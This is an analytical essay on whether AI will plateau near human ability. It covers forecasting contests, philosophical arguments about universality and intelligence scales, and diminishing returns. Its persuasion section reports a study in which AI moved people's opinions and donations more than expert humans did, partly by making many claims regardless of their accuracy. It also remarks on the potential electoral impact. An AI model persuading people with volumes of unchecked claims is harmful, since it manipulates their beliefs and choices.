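In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They think there are few real-world tasks on which AI can "blow past human performance" as it does in chess. In many other areas, they expect a high "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because the events are partly random. They think people's error rates in these areas are already close to that minimum.

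*AI as Normal Technology* draws two predictions from this argument, both quoted in AI Futures Project's critical reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The first is that AI will not "be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly when those humans work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that the same will be true of "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

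The Brier formula proves that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, but only evidence can show whether people are near that limit. AI Futures Project doubts that they are, because the best human performance keeps improving. In 1980 an observer would have thought that professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get. Since then the psychologist Philip Tetlock has identified "superforecasters", people who predict far better than most, and organisers have learned to combine their forecasts. These gains are a good reason not to treat today's record as the limit, but they can't show how much further forecasting could improve, and AI Futures Project concedes that it may not be much.

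### Forecasting tournaments

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that AI models still trailed its professional forecasters, and projected that the models would overtake them by mid-2027. AI agents drew level much sooner on at least one test, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. In July the institute found them statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs finished second and fifth, and people third and fourth.

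These results don't contradict the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Parity falls short of meaningful outperformance, and neither result came from a match against a trained team with its own tools. The Cup also covered a wide range of questions, such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction. Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likens tournament wins to exhibition results. The winner may not be the best forecaster, because there are hundreds of entrants and each question involves so much luck.

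ForecastBench has a different weakness. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that some of its questions concern interest rates, share prices and temperatures, for which a machine can consult long records. New geopolitical situations offer much less data. Good Judgment sells its own forecasts, so it has an interest in the distinction, but the distinction is real. Machines also seem weaker at conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts Alexander consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse at such questions than top superforecasters.

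The prediction will become harder to defend if machines keep improving, but it is uncertain how much they could improve. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, expects little improvement, because the markets in his study beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. Somebody who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The sports markets improved on that by 0.04 points, while Metaculus's professional forecasters improve on it by 0.13, to about 0.12. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

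Alexander gives three rough estimates of how much better a perfect AI forecaster could be than prediction markets. When a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, the AI would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%. The lowest estimate assumes that the AI would improve on markets about as much as markets improve on simple models, and the highest assumes as much room for improvement as in chess. He calls his conversions napkin maths, done partly with AI's help, and puts the chance that machines will go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70%.

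Whether such gains are "meaningful" depends on their use. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs 60 cents, which implies a 60% chance. A trader who knows that the chance is 70% makes an average profit of 10 cents, or 17%, though the two forecasts differ by only 0.01 in average Brier score. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but among a great many traders, a few will do extremely well by luck.

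### Machines against champion debaters

There is better evidence on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

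The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control chats, and how much further the AI models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
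| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent another eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In the first two experiments, no human persuader's estimated effect matched the AI average.

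In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

This is strong evidence against the general view that trained people are close to the limit in persuasion, at least in typed conversations between strangers, because a machine moved the same audience much further. *ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. But the persuasion prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, and agreeing with a policy is not such an act. Giving away money is closer, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted a similar test, in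 which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. The results therefore contradict much of the reasoning behind the prediction, but not the exact prediction itself.

Narayanan is also right that persuasion has limits. He told the digital-rights group EFF that no magic piece of text could persuade you of something you never wanted to believe. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinion was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations.

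The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of factual claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Making more claims was associated with more persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. A machine can therefore greatly outperform people at a task without doing anything a person couldn't do with more time.

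### Whether machines can differ only in speed and memory

The physicist David Deutsch would accept that last point and apply it to all thinking. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
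2. A person with pencil and paper can follow any program, so people are universal in this sense too.
3. People can also create explanations, and no explanation is of a kind that they could never grasp.
4. So a machine can surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can add to their own with computers.

The first premise is standard computer science. The second is true in principle, but the number of steps is enormous. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation every ten seconds without a break would need about 63,000 years to produce that token, and would learn nothing about what the sentence meant. Someone could therefore carry out every step without understanding the result, so the conclusion depends on the third premise.

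Deutsch defends that premise by arguing that anything people could not understand, even with the help of computers, would be inexplicable, and that calling part of the world inexplicable is no better than appealing to magic. This is reasonable as a rule for scientists, who should not give up on a problem, but it is weaker as evidence about brains, because an explanation could exist and still be too large for a person to hold in mind.

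A person reading a proof 17 million lines long, at a minute a line and 2,000 hours a year, would need about 140 years. Mathematicians can divide the work among themselves and look for a shorter proof, as Deutsch would urge them to, but they may not find one. Suppose there were a formula that gave, for every provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in general, so there is no such formula. Even the shortest proofs of some statements must therefore be enormously longer than the statements themselves.

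Deutsch can answer that some proofs would also be too long for any computer in the universe, and that a new idea may shorten a proof that seemed hopelessly long. Both answers are correct, but there are still many proofs that a machine could work through in a day and a person could not finish in a lifetime. A person who reads a line a minute for a 60-year career gets through 7.2 million lines, which a machine that handles a million lines a second would finish in under eight seconds.

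Memory makes a similar difference. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), notes that language models can take in several books in seconds. A person who reads the same books may forget a detail from the first by the time it matters in the fifth, and so may never make a discovery that depends on connecting the two.

Deutsch's argument, if sound, rules out a machine whose thoughts people could never follow even with unlimited time and help, but it allows one that solves in a week what human science would take a thousand years to solve. It sets a ceiling on the kinds of thing machines can understand, while allowing them to be as far ahead of unaided people as their hardware permits.

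### Whether intelligence is a single scale

In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people couldn't do, but nobody considers squirrels more intelligent than people. The same year, François Chollet, who later helped found the ARC Prize, argued that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and surroundings. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all logically possible problems.

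Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence because human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but held that brains are extremely general because, given enough time, memory and data, they could in principle learn anything computable. LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary, and that being able to do something in principle means little if it would be hopelessly inefficient.

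LeCun supported his view with a counting argument. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye. If each is either on or off, there are 2^(1,000,000) possible signals, or about 10^(301,030). A rule that sorts signals into two classes has to give an answer for each, so the number of possible rules is

2^(10^(301,030)).

If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses stored 32 bits, the brain could be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) states, so it could represent only a vanishingly small share of the rules.

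The arithmetic is right, but it applies to machines too. Even a computer with a trillion times the brain's memory would cover a vanishingly small share of the rules. Nearly all of them are arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern to learn, and nobody would want a machine that followed them. Performance matters only on the far smaller set of problems that arise in the world. If people are specialised even within that set, as LeCun believes, machines have more room to overtake them. He has often said that machines will eventually surpass people in every field where people are intelligent.

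Kelly's objection likewise counts against ranking intelligence on a single scale, but it does not show that machines face a ceiling. On his view, a machine could be ahead of people on some dimensions and behind on others, as present models are. But a machine ahead on every dimension would be more capable however the dimensions were weighted. To argue for a ceiling, Kelly has to rely on his further suggestion that each dimension has a limit and that people may be near it. This is again a claim about headroom. It is false for chess and calculation, and it needs separate evidence for every other ability.

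AI Futures Project answers the objection that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale by citing a 2017 parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. Size also has many dimensions, and it is unclear whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. The parody answers the objection if a machine is far ahead of people in every dimension, but it doesn't help with closer cases, such as a model that proves new theorems but can't learn a job by doing it.

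Researchers can also build a single scale if they choose the weights openly. Genewein and colleagues use one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores an agent π by its average performance V on every computable task μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit of description halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count for most. This gives "more intelligent" an exact meaning, though no computer can calculate the score, and the weights depend on the programming language used to describe the tasks. The best possible agent on this scale is a theoretical one that no computer could run.

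Chollet's later definition does suggest a kind of ceiling. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skills, and learning a skill always takes some minimum of experience. A person who solves an ARC puzzle from three examples leaves little room for improvement, because nobody could solve it from none. On puzzles like that, people may be close to the best possible data efficiency. The same can't be assumed for learning a language or a science, where nobody knows the minimum. A machine that learns no more efficiently than people could also become far more skilled through more experience.

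### Whether each gain is harder than the last

Jeffrey Arle's 2025 thesis of "asymptotic intelligence" is one of several arguments from diminishing returns. An asymptote is a value that a curve approaches ever more slowly but never reaches. If intelligence behaved like this, extra computing would eventually add almost nothing to it.

To put the ceiling near people, one has to show both that a machine's performance levels off as its computing grows and that it does so close to the human level. Suppose that a machine's score rises by five points every time its computing grows tenfold. The returns diminish, since each five points takes ten times as much computing as the last, but the score has no ceiling. Now suppose that each tenfold increase closes half the remaining gap to 100, so that the score goes from 50 to 75 and then to 87.5. This score has a ceiling, but if people score 60, the machine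 passes them at the first step.

Text prediction is a real example of a task with a ceiling, since the scaling law for language models includes a minimum loss that no model can beat. People are not close to that minimum. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even quite small language models at guessing the next token.

Diminishing returns are a better argument against rapid progress than against machines eventually going far beyond people. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) argues that forecasts of self-improving machines quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Research does tend to get harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers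 as in the early 1970s. But companies hired those researchers, and the doubling continued at a higher cost.

The speed of AI progress will also depend on how fast effort grows compared with the effort each further gain requires. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gets 1.5 times better for its price, spending on it grows 2.5 times and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective computing by about 11, which they round down to ten. In the first invented example, a tenfold increase each year would mean five more points a year. If spending stopped growing, the factor would be 4.5 and the gain about 3.3 points a year. They think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together, but they can't say where it will. They work for a company that is trying to build such systems.

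### Limits on thinking and limits on what it can achieve

Another reason for diminishing returns is that some knowledge comes only from slow experiments. Narayanan told EFF that doctors are limited by how little medical research has discovered about the body, and that faster computing would not change this. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however clever the person or machine that designed it.

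The pace of experiments limits progress, but better thinking can still speed progress up by making experiments more productive. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If a machine chose candidates so well that five in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many approved drugs, even though each trial would take as long as before.

Institutions also slow AI's effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building products on it, early adoption of those products, and the slower adaptation of people and organisations. In a guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to AI systems. AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study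 in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to adopt it. That is evidence that individuals adopt chatbots quickly, but a new drug still needs a regulator's approval, which takes longer than starting to use a chatbot.

These limits apply to what thinking can achieve rather than to thinking itself, and they would constrain a perfect reasoner just as they constrain people. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related distinction when they argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. Genewein and colleagues expect machines to pass the human level, but they also warn that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent and might be unable to cure ageing. People who disagree about how intelligent machines can become may therefore agree about how soon machines could cure a disease.

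Conversely, a small advantage in ability can have a large effect. A conversation with an AI moved opinion by only 1.9 points after several months, but a lasting shift of that size across an electorate would decide many close elections.
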